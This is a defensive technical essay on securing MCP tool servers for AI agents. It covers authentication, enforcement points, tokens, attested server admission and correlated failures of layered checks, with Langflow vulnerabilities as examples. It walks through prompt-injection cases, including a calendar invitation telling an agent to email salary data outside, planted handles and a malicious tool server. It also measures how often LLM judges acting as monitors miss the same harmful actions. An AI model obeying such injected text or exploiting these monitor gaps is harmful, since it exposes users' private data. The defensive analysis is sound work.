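Authentication comes first because authorization and auditing both depend on knowing which principal, such as a user or program, made a request. This ordering is older than AI agents. *Computer security in the real world* (Lampson, 2004) called authentication, authorization and auditing the "gold standard" of security. In MIT PDOS's lecture notes, *architecting a secure system*, a computer associates each request with a principal, decides whether that principal may make it, and keeps track of what each principal has requested.

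Lampson also had a practical reason to care about identity. He argued that real-world security depends more on punishment than on locks, and that attackers on a network are hard to find, let alone punish. His earlier text *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* defines authentication as determining who is responsible for a request, and pairs it with individual accountability. The threat of dismissal might deter clerk 27 from misusing customer records but cannot deter the support agent, so accountability requires the insurer to be able to trace the agent's call to a person.

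Lampson's gold standard does not include input validation, and his paper sets aside buffer overruns, in which a program accepts more data than it has reserved space for. The gold standard is therefore no reason to put authentication before validation.

### The argument step by step

*Practical Principles for Computer Security* (Lampson, 2006) describes a permission rule as a principal, an operation and an object. In one of its examples, Jones may pay invoice 432 on account Q34. At the insurer, a rule might allow clerk 27 to update the address on record 4182. The tool call contains the operation, `update_address`, and the object, 4182, but not the principal, so the server needs another way to find out which rule applies.

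Authentication verifies that callers are who they say they are. The server needs this check because anyone could claim to be "clerk 27".

A little set notation shows what happens without it. Let *Pₛ* be the set of all operations, each on a particular object, that caller *s* may perform. A server that cannot tell callers apart has to apply a single set *Q* to everyone. If every caller is to be able to work, *Q* must contain everything that any of them may do. If no caller is to exceed their rights, *Q* can contain only what all of them may do:

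⋃ Pₛ ⊆ Q ⊆ ⋂ Pₛ

Both conditions can hold only if every *Pₛ* is the same. Suppose the insurer lets all staff look up any customer but restricts changes by branch:

| Caller | Look up a customer | Change a Leeds record | Change a Bristol record | Export the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds clerk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bristol clerk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
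| Everyone, if all staff must be able to work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone, if nobody may exceed their rights | Yes | No | No | No |

Without authentication, the insurer must either let every clerk export the customer list or stop everyone from changing addresses. If outsiders can also reach the server, the stricter option must refuse even lookups, because outsiders have no rights at all.

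An audit log also depends on authentication. It can record that someone changed customer 4182's address at 11:42, but unless it also records a verified caller, an investigator cannot tell whether clerk 27, clerk 31 or a thief made the change.

Each agent also needs its own identity and credentials so that the insurer can revoke its access individually. If fifty agents shared them, cutting off one would cut off the other forty-nine. Surapani and colleagues list several reasons to withdraw access, including a finished task, a leaked credential, a change of model and a detected injection. They also recommend marking an identity as suspended or retired instead of deleting it, so that old audit records still refer to a known agent.

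A shared key solves only part of the authentication problem. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out that when all employees use one token, the log records every action under the same identity, and an attacker who compromises any employee's system gets the whole organisation's token. They recommend a separate login for each user. All three work for security or compliance companies, but their point about shared tokens follows from how such tokens work.

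Validation depends on identity much less, since only the check on the caller's own rights always requires knowing who the caller is. Some validation has to happen before authentication, because the server must read the request to find the token. Callers without a token can therefore exploit a flaw in the code that reads requests.

### What happens on servers that skip it

Huang and colleagues found unsafe authorization in 2,846 of 6,137 MCP servers (46.4%), but this headline figure combines different problems. Adding up the study's counts for each category of server gives:

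| Problem | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One authorization, stored and reused for later calls | 242 |
| Checks at the time of the call that are partial or rely on stored state | 1,639 |

The figures add up to more than 2,846 because some servers have more than one problem.

Huang and colleagues study what they call caller identity confusion, in which a server lets one caller act on an approval another caller obtained. The 242 servers that store and reuse an authorization fit this description. The 1,279 without a check do not, because anyone who can reach them can use their tools without approval. Huang and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,639 reuse an approval and how many merely have incomplete checks. One caller's approval could therefore serve others on at least 242 servers and at most about 1,880. Even the higher number is under a third of the sample,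 so it does not support the paper's statement that most servers rely on an earlier authorization.

However, the headline percentage may be slightly low, because the breakdown covers only about 5,400 servers, and 2,846 is 53% of those. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Of the roughly 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, the study rated 23 as secure.

All these figures come from public code, and Huang and colleagues did not test any live servers. Their smaller check of 87 popular MCP projects gives a better idea of how often the problem is serious. Eight had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

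A missing authentication check at a tool server also weakens the logs of the services behind it. Some of the servers in the study log in to Slack or Amazon's cloud once, at startup, with a powerful credential, and then use it for every caller. An intruder's requests therefore reach Slack as valid requests from a known account, and Slack's own log would not help an investigator separate them from legitimate ones.

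Huang and colleagues recommend tying each authorization to the caller who obtained it. Their sample design does this during the opening handshake, which MCP removed in July 2026, so a server now has to identify the caller from the token on each request. The sample code also compares a stored client ID with a name passed in by the caller, which gives no protection unless the server has verified that name.

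Zhou and colleagues found a customer-records server with no login, which left more than 5,000 records open to anyone who connected. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists the case as CVE-2025-61510.

The other controls would have done little on their own. Input validation would not have blocked the queries, because they were valid. Making the server read-only would not have helped, because reading the records was the harm. The company could not have restricted access to only its sales staff, because the server could not identify them, and a log would not have distinguished their lookups from those of strangers. A firewall could have blocked outsiders, but everyone inside the company would still have had the same access. A single server is good evidence of how the harm occurs, but it does not show how common the harm is.

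### Langflow's automatic superuser

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents, and it can offer the workflows people build with it as MCP tools. It had user accounts, but its auto-login setting, which was on by default, signed visitors in without a password as a superuser with full administrative rights.

IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, has published several warnings about anonymous access. In July, IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) disclosed that anyone who could reach a Langflow server with auto-login on could obtain a superuser token valid for 365 days. In August, another *Security Bulletin* disclosed that Langflow also treated unauthenticated MCP callers as the superuser when the MCP Composer component was running. IBM described this as an incomplete fix of an earlier problem.

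On 28 October, IBM disclosed two more critical flaws in Langflow (The Hacker News, *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers*, 2026). One let callers without an account bypass authentication, and the other let them run code on the server. IBM rated both 9.8 out of 10 for severity. According to Trent's *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (2026), the bypass gave an anonymous caller a full superuser session because earlier repairs had shortened the token's life but hadn't stopped anonymous callers from getting one.

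| Disclosed in 2026 | What a caller without an account could get | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | A superuser token valid for a year | 1.0.0–1.10.0 | 1.10.1 |
| 21 August | Superuser treatment on some MCP connections | 1.0.0–1.11.1 | 1.11.2 |
| 28 October | A superuser session and the ability to run code | 1.0.0–1.12.8 | 1.13.0 |

Trent's account is a personal blog post, but it is consistent with IBM's description of one October flaw as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". IBM does not say whether servers with auto-login turned off are vulnerable to the October flaws. Version 1.13.0 turns auto-login off by default.

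Langflow shows why the other controls need a verified caller and not just a named one. Its permission rules correctly allowed the superuser to do anything, but Langflow had mistakenly assigned that identity to a stranger. A log that recorded the account name would also have attributed the stranger's actions to an administrator.

The severity of these flaws is clearer than the harm they caused. As of 30 October, neither of the two critical flaws was in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The catalogue did include six other Langflow flaws.

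### Can a server do without it?

A server that only reads data, or that runs in a sandbox, limits the damage an unknown caller can do. This is enough for some servers, such as one that provides weather forecasts, because everyone has the same right to the data. A server can also enforce a rule that nobody may write files without knowing who is calling.

Isolation may even deserve to come first, but it does not replace authentication. *Perspectives on security* (Lampson, 2015) starts with a boundary that confines attacks to a few channels, then adds access control, which includes authentication, for the requests that pass through them. A useful server needs some of those channels. The insurer can put its records server in a sandbox with no access to the internet or other files, but the server will still need its connection to the customer database, and the sandbox cannot control which clerk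 may use that connection to change record 4182. Huang and colleagues similarly conclude that sandboxing reduces the harm from caller confusion without removing its cause.

Slides published by Microsoft (2016) list firewalls, sandboxes and checks inside applications as layers of defence, and add "All need authentication". This is too strong for a sandbox that applies one rule to everything inside it, but it is true of a sandbox that gives different programs different rights, because it has to identify the programs.

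Capability systems are a more serious challenge to the argument, because they give callers different rights without identifying them. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object that also grants permission to use it. Anyone who holds the capability can use the object, just as anyone who holds a key can open the door. Macaroons, which an agent can narrow before passing them on, work this way.

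Suppose the insurer posts customer 4182 a letter with a single-use link for changing the address on their record. When someone opens the link, the server checks that it is genuine and unused, but does not need to know who opened it. Another customer's link works only for that customer's record, so the two callers have different permissions though neither has logged in. The insurer can cancel one link without affecting the other, and its log can record which link was used for each change.

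This disproves the strict version of the dependency argument. The server must tell credentials apart to give them separate permissions, log their use separately and revoke them, but it need not identify the people or programs that hold them. The server must still verify that the link is genuine, and the insurer must still decide who should receive it. The insurer had to know where customer 4182 lived to send the link to the right person. With capabilities, much of the identification therefore happens when the capability is issued instead of when it is used.

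The same applies to software. Surapani and colleagues suggest giving a program a basic identity when it starts, then granting authority for a specific action only after checking the user, the policy and the proposed call. The basic identity should carry little authority, because otherwise it alone would give access to everything.

Using capabilities sacrifices accountability because anyone who holds one can use it. If an insurer mails a customer an access link and a neighbour opens the letter and uses the link, the insurer can look up whom it sent the link to, but not who used it. OAuth bearer tokens have the same weakness.

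### What an anonymous log can reveal

Logs can be useful even when they contain no names. Errico and colleagues recommend learning what normal use looks like and raising an alert when an agent departs from it. Some of their signals need an identity, such as the tools each user or role typically calls, but an anonymous log is enough to detect others, such as a sudden rise in the volume of data or activity outside working hours. If the insurer's staff normally look up 5,000 customers a day, an anonymous log would easily reveal an intruder who looked up another 5,000 overnight.

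A patient intruder is harder to notice. Suppose that fifty clerks each make 100 lookups a day, and someone using clerk 27's access adds 100 more:

| What the insurer counts | Normal day | Day with the intruder | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lookups | 5,000 | 5,100 | 2% |
| Lookups under clerk 27's identity | 100 | 200 | 100% |

A 2% increase could be an ordinary busy day, but a clerk whose lookups double overnight is worth investigating. The insurer could try to tell callers apart by network address instead, but clerks in one office may share an address, and an intruder can change theirs.

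Identity also affects how the insurer can respond to an alert. With separate credentials, it can suspend clerk 27's access and let the other forty-nine continue, whereas with an anonymous log it may have to shut down the records server for everyone while it investigates. Anonymous logs are therefore reasonable for detecting large attacks, but poor for containing them or finding out who was responsible.

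### When the login is valid

The attribution gap can make an authenticated call harder to investigate than an anonymous one. For example, one agent may have lost the user's request when it passed work to another agent.

Surapani and colleagues also warn about shadow agents, agents or scripts that people run without registering them with their organisation. If a clerk writes a script that uses the support agent's key, the records server receives the usual key and the log shows the usual name, so nobody reading the log would know that the script existed. Strict registration can make this worse by encouraging staff to avoid it, so Surapani and colleagues recommend making the approved way of setting up an agent the easier one.

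In these cases, a valid login can create false confidence. Investigators may stop early if an entry has the wrong name, whereas they would know to look elsewhere if it were marked "unknown caller". Giving each agent its own credential and passing on the user's identity with each task is a better remedy than removing authentication, which would let outsiders in without making the script or the lost request any easier to trace.

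A server can also authenticate a caller correctly and then ignore the result. Langflow versions before 1.5.1 also had this problem, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34046 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. With authentication switched on, the program did not check who owned a workflow before returning it. Any logged-in user could read, change or delete other people's workflows, including any secret keys stored in them, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-34046*.

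IBM's August bulletin described a similar flaw. Langflow checked ownership in the current version of one function but not in an older version that still worked, so a logged-in user could run another customer's private workflows. Another IBM security bulletin described a third flaw, in which Langflow stored connections to MCP servers under each server's display name without recording the user. If two logged-in users gave their servers the same name, the second could receive data from the first user's server.

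In all three cases, Langflow had verified who the user was but did not use that information when deciding what to return. A stronger password would not have helped. The program needed to check ownership on every request and store each user's connections separately.

### What needs a verified caller

How much the insurer needs authentication depends on what it is trying to achieve:

| Goal | Is a verified caller necessary? | What works without one |
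|---|---|---|
| Stop an address from acting as a database command | No | A parameterised query |
| Prevent everyone from exporting the customer list | No | Removing the export tool |
| Notice an unusually large number of lookups | No, but it makes small changes visible | Counting all calls |
| Give callers different rights | Usually | A separate capability for each caller |
| Cut off one caller | Usually | Cancelling that caller's capability |
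| Hold a person responsible for a call | Yes | Nothing in the tool server's own log |

Only accountability strictly requires the insurer to know who was behind a call. Giving callers different rights, or revoking one caller's access without affecting the others, requires separate credentials, which are usually managed through verified identities. Identity is useful but not essential for detecting attacks, and it makes no difference to most input validation.

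The best order for adding controls therefore varies. If a public weather server has a command injection flaw, its developer should fix that before adding a login, because any registered user could still exploit the flaw. The insurer's records server holds private data and serves staff with different rights, so it should not be open to the network until it can authenticate its callers. It should also use parameterised queries from the first day, because clerks' agents may send it harmful arguments.

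Authentication is never enough on its own, because a caller with a verified identity can still make a harmful call, such as sending a customer's mail to a thief's address.

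## Where should the checks run?

The insurer can check the clerk's change of address at several places between the model's output and the customer database. A policy enforcement point is a place where a program can allow, change or refuse a call. Its position determines what information it has and which calls must pass through it.

### Four positions

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to run these checks. The four most relevant to the insurer are the agent's host, a gateway, the records server and the customer database. A gateway is a program that routes an organisation's calls from many agents to many tool servers.

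| Enforcement point | Information it has | What it can block | How a call might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's host | The clerk's request, the policyholder's letter, earlier tool results and the proposed call | Any call the model proposes | A script or second agent calls the records server by another route |
| Gateway | The token, tool name and arguments of each call to the servers behind it | Any call to those servers | The agent uses a local server or connects directly to a remote one |
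| Records server | The token, the arguments and the customer's record | Any use of its own tools | A program connects directly to the database |
| Customer database | The database command and the account that sent it | Any change to its data | No call can avoid it, but clerks' requests all look alike |

A check placed closer to the model has more information about the task but less control over other routes to the data. The insurer can close some of those routes, for example by configuring the records server to accept connections only from the gateway. That would not cover local servers, whose messages never cross the network.

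Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for running agents, has strong control over an agent's calls but little information about its task. Surapani and colleagues conclude from its documentation that every call passes through Amazon's permission system, which checks the action and the resource. But the agent runs under a service role, an identity for a program, so the permission system cannot identify the person the agent is working for.

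### The calendar invitation

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains injected text asking for the user's salary information to go to an outside email address. With an enforcement point that has the full history of the task, the sequence is:

| Step | Event | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for the summary | The agent may read this week's calendar and do nothing else |
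| 2 | The agent requests the calendar entries | Allowed |
| 3 | The entries arrive, including the invitation | None, but the system labels their text as untrusted |
| 4 | The agent tries to look up the user's salary | Refused |
| 5 | The agent tries to email the outside address | Refused |
| 6 | The enforcement point writes the details to a hash-chained log | None |
| 7 | The user reviews the refusal | The user can confirm it, approve the action once or allow a narrower one |

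The trace is a constructed example, so it does not show how often a real system would decide correctly.

Both actions were refused because the user's request did not cover them and because they came from untrusted text. Neither reason depends on recognising the text as malicious. The limited permission would have been enough here, but the untrusted label would matter if the user had also asked the agent to email the summary to colleagues. The agent would then have permission to send email, but a check could still catch the outside address because it came from untrusted text. The second refusal is useful even though the first protected the salary, because the email could still have disclosed the calendar.

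The decision about the email changes with the position of the check:

| Where the check runs | What it knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Host, looking only at the proposed call | The tool and the recipient | Refuse outside recipients, without knowing that the invitation supplied this one |
| Host, tracking where text came from | The user's request, the invitation and the proposed email | Refuse this email but allow one the user asked for |
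| Gateway or email tool server | A valid token and an outside recipient | Refuse every outside email or allow this one |
| Email service | The sending account and the message | Apply the same all-or-nothing rule, whatever route the email took |

The salary lookup is even harder to judge at the system that receives it. Employees can usually view their own salary, so a personnel system that received the user's valid credentials would have no obvious reason to refuse the request.

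Running the checks in only one place is not enough. The host has the invitation and the user's request, but a script that uses the same token can bypass the host. The email service receives every message but has no record of what the agent read.

One remedy is for the host to send evidence of its decision with the call. After approving an email, the host could obtain a token valid only for that recipient, and the email service could reject any message without one. Surapani and colleagues describe a related arrangement in which a service rejects calls that lack evidence of whose authority the agent is using. This arrangement would require agents, identity providers, gateways and servers to use a common format, which they have not yet agreed on.

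The insurer can have each enforcement point make the decisions it has the information for. The host can check that customer number 4182 matches the clerk's request. The gateway can block `export_customers` for all clerks, the records server can enforce the branch rule, and the database can prevent the server's account from deleting records.

### What a gateway can read

Before July 2026, a gateway had to read the body of a message to find out which tool it called. Clients must now copy the tool's name into an HTTP header, so a gateway can block `export_customers` by reading the header alone. A tool server can also ask clients to copy particular arguments. The records server could do this for the customer number by adding a line to its input schema:

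```json
"customer_id": {
  "type": "integer",
  "minimum": 1,
  "x-mcp-header": "Customer"
}
```

The clerk's call would then carry the header `Mcp-Param-Customer: 4182`. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that gateways can use such headers to limit traffic, for example by region or customer organisation.

Copying arguments into headers can expose private data. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn in *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis for the security company Akamai, that every proxy and logging system along the route can read the headers. The insurer might accept this for a customer number but not for a home address.

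If a message's headers and body name different tools, a gateway that reads only the headers would check one call and the server would run another. The Model Context Protocol requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and reject a mismatch, but this works only if the server's developer has implemented the comparison. If the insurer does not trust every server behind its gateway to do this, the gateway should read the body as well, although that gives up some of the convenience of the headers.

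### Why servers must not forward tokens

Suppose the records server uses a separate print service to send customer 4182 a letter confirming the new address. The Model Context Protocol forbids the records server from forwarding the clerk's token to the print service, though that would be the simplest design. A tool server must check each token's audience and use a separate token for any service it calls.

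Forwarding a token can let callers bypass checks. If the support agent's token also worked at the print service, the agent, or anyone who stole the token, could call that service directly and avoid the records server's address checks and rate limits. The print service might also accept a token as already validated when the records server had only passed it on.

It also makes the logs less reliable. Model Context Protocol's security guidance explains that the second service's log may show a different identity from that of the server that sent the request. For example, the print service might record a request as coming from the support agent when the records server sent it. The records server may also be unable to tell its callers apart, because it may not be able to read a token meant for another service.

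A separate token correctly identifies the records server to the print service, but it doesn't show that clerk 27 was involved. The insurer can preserve that information by using token exchange or by giving both services a shared identifier for the task.

### What the July 2026 revision left to developers

The July 2026 revision removed protocol sessions, so a server that keeps state between calls must create its own identifier, called a handle, such as the job number for a supervisor's export. The client sends the handle back as an ordinary tool argument.

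Because the handle is a tool argument, it passes through the model's conversation. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that injected text could expose a handle or plant one there, and describes such a handle as a valid credential. That is true only if the server does not check who sent it. Model Context Protocol recommends storing each handle under the user's verified identity. On the records server, the check could be:

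```python
job = export_jobs.get((token.user_id, handle))
if job is None:
    raise PermissionError("No such export for this user")
```

If clerk 31 sends the supervisor's handle, the server finds no matching job. This check would not help if injected text misled the supervisor's own agent, because that agent has the right identity.

Some accounts overstate how new this duty is. Guidance for earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol already prohibited using sessions for authentication and recommended tying each session ID to a user, so developers who followed it have less to change.

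Zavodchik and colleagues identify other duties that developers now have. A server can pause a task, for example to wait for a person's approval, and give the client a record of the unfinished work to send back later. A dishonest client could alter that record, so the specification tells developers to verify its integrity, but it does not prescribe a method. The records server could compute an HMAC over the record, the user's identity and an expiry time, then reject any returned record that did not match.

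The metadata in each request is also unsigned, so a field describing the caller as an administrator is not proof that it is one. A client can also start a long-running, resource-intensive task with one small request and then disconnect. Zavodchik and colleagues recommend resource quotas, which the insurer could apply to each verified caller.

Akamai credits the revision with removing the risk of stolen protocol sessions and limiting unexpected prompts from servers. It also says the revision forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1, although authorization is still optional. The analysis predates the final release and describes possible attacks, not observed ones. Akamai also sells products to protect against these attacks. Still, most of the warnings follow from the protocol's design, since a server cannot safely trust data that a client can change.

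The revision affects gateways as well. Kale concludes that they now have to inspect every call, not just the start of a session.

### Approving a server before using it

The insurer also needs to decide which outside servers its agents may use. An encrypted connection shows that the host has reached the intended address, and OAuth establishes whether the user may use the server. Neither shows whether the insurer has approved the server as a source of tools, or for what kind of data.

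Metere proposes attested tool-server admission to fill this gap. Each server publishes a signed document that gives its identity and the most sensitive level of data it is approved to handle. Before using the server, the host checks the signature against a fixed list of trusted keys. It also checks that the key has not expired and that its owner may approve servers for that level. If the document names particular web hosts, the server must be on one of them. Finally, the host compares the server's level with the level the task requires:

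rank(server) ≥ rank(required)

Suppose public data has rank 0, internal data rank 1 and confidential data rank 2. An address-lookup service approved for internal data would pass the check for a task with internal data, but not for one with confidential data.

The host keeps a separate list of permitted tools for each approved server. It refuses calls to any other tool before sending them, even if the server advertises that tool. Metere developed the system so that an agent could use Google's Gmail server to search and draft messages but not delete them.

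All 48 of the system's automated tests passed. In a larger test, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list and 14,378 forged approval documents, and the host rejected them all. These rejections add little evidence, because the host accepts only exact matches to the listed names and the model did not have the private key needed to sign a document. A smaller set of tests was more informative because it revealed that an earlier version did not properly tie a document to the server's web host, a flaw Metere then fixed.

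The system also worked with Google's live Gmail server, where it allowed a listed tool and refused an unlisted one. Google does not publish an approval document, so the host used a locally signed record instead. The test is therefore stronger evidence for the tool list than for the signed documents, which are useful only if other companies publish them.

Metere's company, Enclawed, ships the system, but the July 2026 revision of MCP did not adopt it. That revision also removed the opening handshake that one of the two proposed ways to deliver the document relied on. The main method, a file at a standard web address, does not need the handshake.

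Attested admission does not stop an approved server from misusing a permitted tool, and it does not inspect the data sent to that server. Approval covers the whole server, so a public search tool and a sensitive messaging tool on the same server have the same level. The documents have no expiry date of their own, and a compromised signing key cannot be revoked online.

The system also does not detect changes to a tool after approval, so it could have missed the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration, which changed its tool descriptions after the second use. Metere suggests adding a separate monitor that compares each tool with the version the host first received.

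### Delay and gateway failure

Every check takes time. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a simple firewall or database permission check takes microseconds, while a check that considers the task, the chain of delegation and the origin of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. If an agent makes *n* calls one after another and each check takes *t* seconds, the added delay is

D = n × t

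If each check took 100 milliseconds, checking the clerk's two calls would add 0.2 seconds, which the clerk would hardly notice. Checking a task with 200 calls would add 20 seconds, or 40 seconds with full checks at two enforcement points.

The obvious ways to save time on checks can create security gaps. If a gateway reuses an earlier decision, it may allow a call even though the user has since cancelled the task or the agent has since read an injected instruction. Surapani and colleagues suggest giving familiar, low-risk calls a quick check and the rest a full one. However, an attacker could try to make a harmful call look familiar, or submit enough borderline calls to use up the capacity for full checks.

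An overloaded gateway affects every agent that depends on it. If the insurer's gateway refuses calls when it cannot check them, clerks cannot update addresses until it recovers. If it lets unchecked calls through, an attacker has a reason to overload it. Refusing is safer for changes and exports, and the insurer could keep an ordinary staff screen available for urgent work.

Running several copies of the gateway reduces the risk of an outage. The July 2026 revision makes this easier, because any copy can handle any request without sharing a protocol session. But copies do not protect against a mistake in the rules, since every copy would apply it.

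An attacker who controls the gateway can do more damage than an outage. The gateway handles the tokens and arguments of every call through it, so the attacker could copy customer data or replace 12 Mill Lane with another address. The records server should therefore check the token and the branch rule itself, but those checks would not detect a changed address in an otherwise valid call.

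## Do the controls protect more together than apart?

If the insurer's gateway and its records server both check a call, a harmful call has to get past both. The second check adds protection by stopping harmful calls that the first misses, so it helps less if the two tend to miss the same calls.

### When the chances multiply

Protections compound when each one stops a share of the harmful calls that the others miss. Suppose a harmful call must pass three independent checks, which let through 10%, 20% and 30% of such calls. These rates are invented. The share that passes all three is

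0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006

or 0.6%, whereas the strictest check alone would let through 10%. This calculation is the usual argument for defence in depth, the practice of protecting a system with several layers. People rarely carry it out for real systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the checks are independent, meaning that a call's success at one check does not change its chances at the next. The general rule uses conditional probabilities:

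P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Here P(B | A) is the chance that a harmful call passes check B, given that it has passed check A. If the two checks tend to miss the same harmful calls, this chance is higher than B's pass rate for all harmful calls.

Suppose a shared fault opens all three checks 5% of the time, and they work independently the rest of the time. The share of harmful calls that gets through is now

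0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 = 0.0557

or about 5.6%, which is nine times as much as before. Better checks would hardly help, because even three perfect ones would let through 5% while the fault lasted.

Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem. With the fault included, the three checks individually let through 14.5%, 24% and 33.5% of harmful calls. Multiplying these rates would predict that 1.2% get through all three, about a fifth of the true figure.

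Controls that depend on the same component can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. At the insurer, the most likely common cause is the login system, which identifies the clerk, issues the scopes and supplies the name for the log. Someone who stole its signing key could create a token for any clerk with any scope. Authentication would succeed, the scope check would allow the call and the log would record the wrong person. The parameterised query would still work because it does not depend on the token. In Langflow, one default setting, the automatic superuser, similarly undermined the login, permissions and logs.

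*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a wider common cause of failure. Every security guarantee depends on a trusted computing base, which includes the operating system, the isolation between programs and the code that enforces the rules. If an attacker takes over the machine that runs the records server, all the checks on that machine fail together.

### Why separate checks miss the same calls

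Checks can also fail together even when they share no component. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had independently written from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Later researchers found the same pattern in programs written by twelve AI models. A majority vote among five of those programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if they had failed independently.

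Two checks can both miss a harmful call more often than multiplying their miss rates predicts, simply because some calls are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of all harmful calls are obvious, and each check stops all of them. The other half are subtle, and each check independently misses 20% of those. Each check then misses 10% of all harmful calls, so multiplying the two rates predicts that 1% get past both. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%.

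Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two checks that examine the same input:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. In the example with obvious and subtle calls, a ρ of only 0.11 doubles the share that gets through.

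Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on agents' actions fail together. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a check should have blocked. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules examined each action, and so did four language models acting as judges. Two of the pairs gave these results:

| Pair of checks | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
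|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

The effective number of independent layers, *n*, is ln *P* / ln *g*, where *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, *n* is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. Combining the rules with one judge gave about two layers. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

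A check's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the other checks. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting actions sent to a person for review as misses), but it caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges.

The results support combining different kinds of check, but they do not prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang found no correlation between them on the pooled data, but the test was too small to rule one out. On another team's collection of risky commands, the rules and judges overlapped much more. The rules also missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in an area they were not written for, and a check that weak adds little even if its misses are independent. No attacker adapted to the checks during the test.

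### Which control stops which trouble

So far, the calculations have treated harmful calls as one group. In practice, a control's pass rate depends on where the trouble comes from. At the insurer, the four controls would have these effects:

| Source of trouble | Authentication | Scoped permissions | Input validation | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous outsider | Refuses the call | Cannot give the outsider different rights from staff without a credential | Blocks database commands, but not ordinary lookups | Records the calls without a name |
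| Stolen token | Accepts the call until the token expires or the insurer revokes it | Limit the thief to the token's scopes | Blocks database commands, but not ordinary lookups | Records the calls under the clerk's name, but may reveal unusual use |
| Agent misled by injected text | Accepts the call | Block an export, but not a change of address | Blocks an invalid address, but not a thief's real one | Records the change and the clerk's name |
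| Malicious tool server | Accepts calls from an agent that the server has misled | Limit what the misled agent can do on other servers | Rejects malformed results, but not plausible text | Records the agent's calls to honest servers |
| Agent's own mistake | Accepts the call | Block it only if they are limited to customer 4182 | Blocks a customer number that does not exist, but not 4128 | Helps the insurer find and reverse the change |

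A legitimate agent that is following injected text always passes authentication, so authentication adds no direct protection against it. If the invented pass rates of 10%, 20% and 30% belonged to authentication, permissions and validation, the calculation for an injected call would be

1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

Six percent of calls get through, ten times the original 0.6%. Authentication helps only indirectly, by identifying whose permissions the later checks should apply and whose name they should record.

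*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups injected text with poisoned tool descriptions. Both come from an external adversary, who cannot communicate with the agent directly but can change material it reads. This attacker never logs in to the records server, so the server has no suspicious login to refuse.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, states a stronger version as a theorem: a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. But many harmful calls cross several layers, and the theorem does not cover those. A scope check on the records server cannot detect the instruction hidden in the policyholder's letter, but it can still block the resulting export.

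Controls that stop different kinds of harmful calls can block more together than we would predict by multiplying the shares that each lets through. Suppose half of the harmful calls come from anonymous outsiders and half from misled agents. Authentication stops all the outsiders but none of the misled agents, and a limit on arguments does the reverse. Each control lets through half of the harmful calls, so multiplication predicts that 25% will pass both, but none do. However, neither control backs up the other, so if either fails, half of the harmful calls get through.

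Errico and colleagues write that no single control fully mitigates any threat to MCP, which is usually true but has exceptions. For example, a parameterised query fully prevents an address from being run as a command in that query, so a second check for database commands would add little.

### Chance, size and time until discovery

A control can make harm less likely, limit its size or help someone discover it sooner. For a thief who keeps reading records until someone intervenes, the expected number of stolen records is

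P × min(r × T, M)

*P* is the chance that the thief gets in, *r* is the number of records the thief reads per day, *T* is the number of days until someone stops the theft, and *M* is the number of records the thief's permissions cover. Authentication and validation mainly reduce *P*. Scoped permissions reduce *P* for forbidden calls and *M* for the rest. Logs mainly reduce *T*, and only if someone reads them or an alert uses them.

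Suppose a thief uses clerk 27's token, renewing it when necessary, to read 100 records a day for 60 days, or 6,000 records in all. If the token covered only the 1,000 customers of the Leeds branch, the loss would stop at 1,000. If a daily review of the log exposed the theft after two days, the loss would be 200, with or without the branch limit. But a faster thief could copy every available record within an hour, before anyone read the log, and then only the branch limit would reduce the loss.

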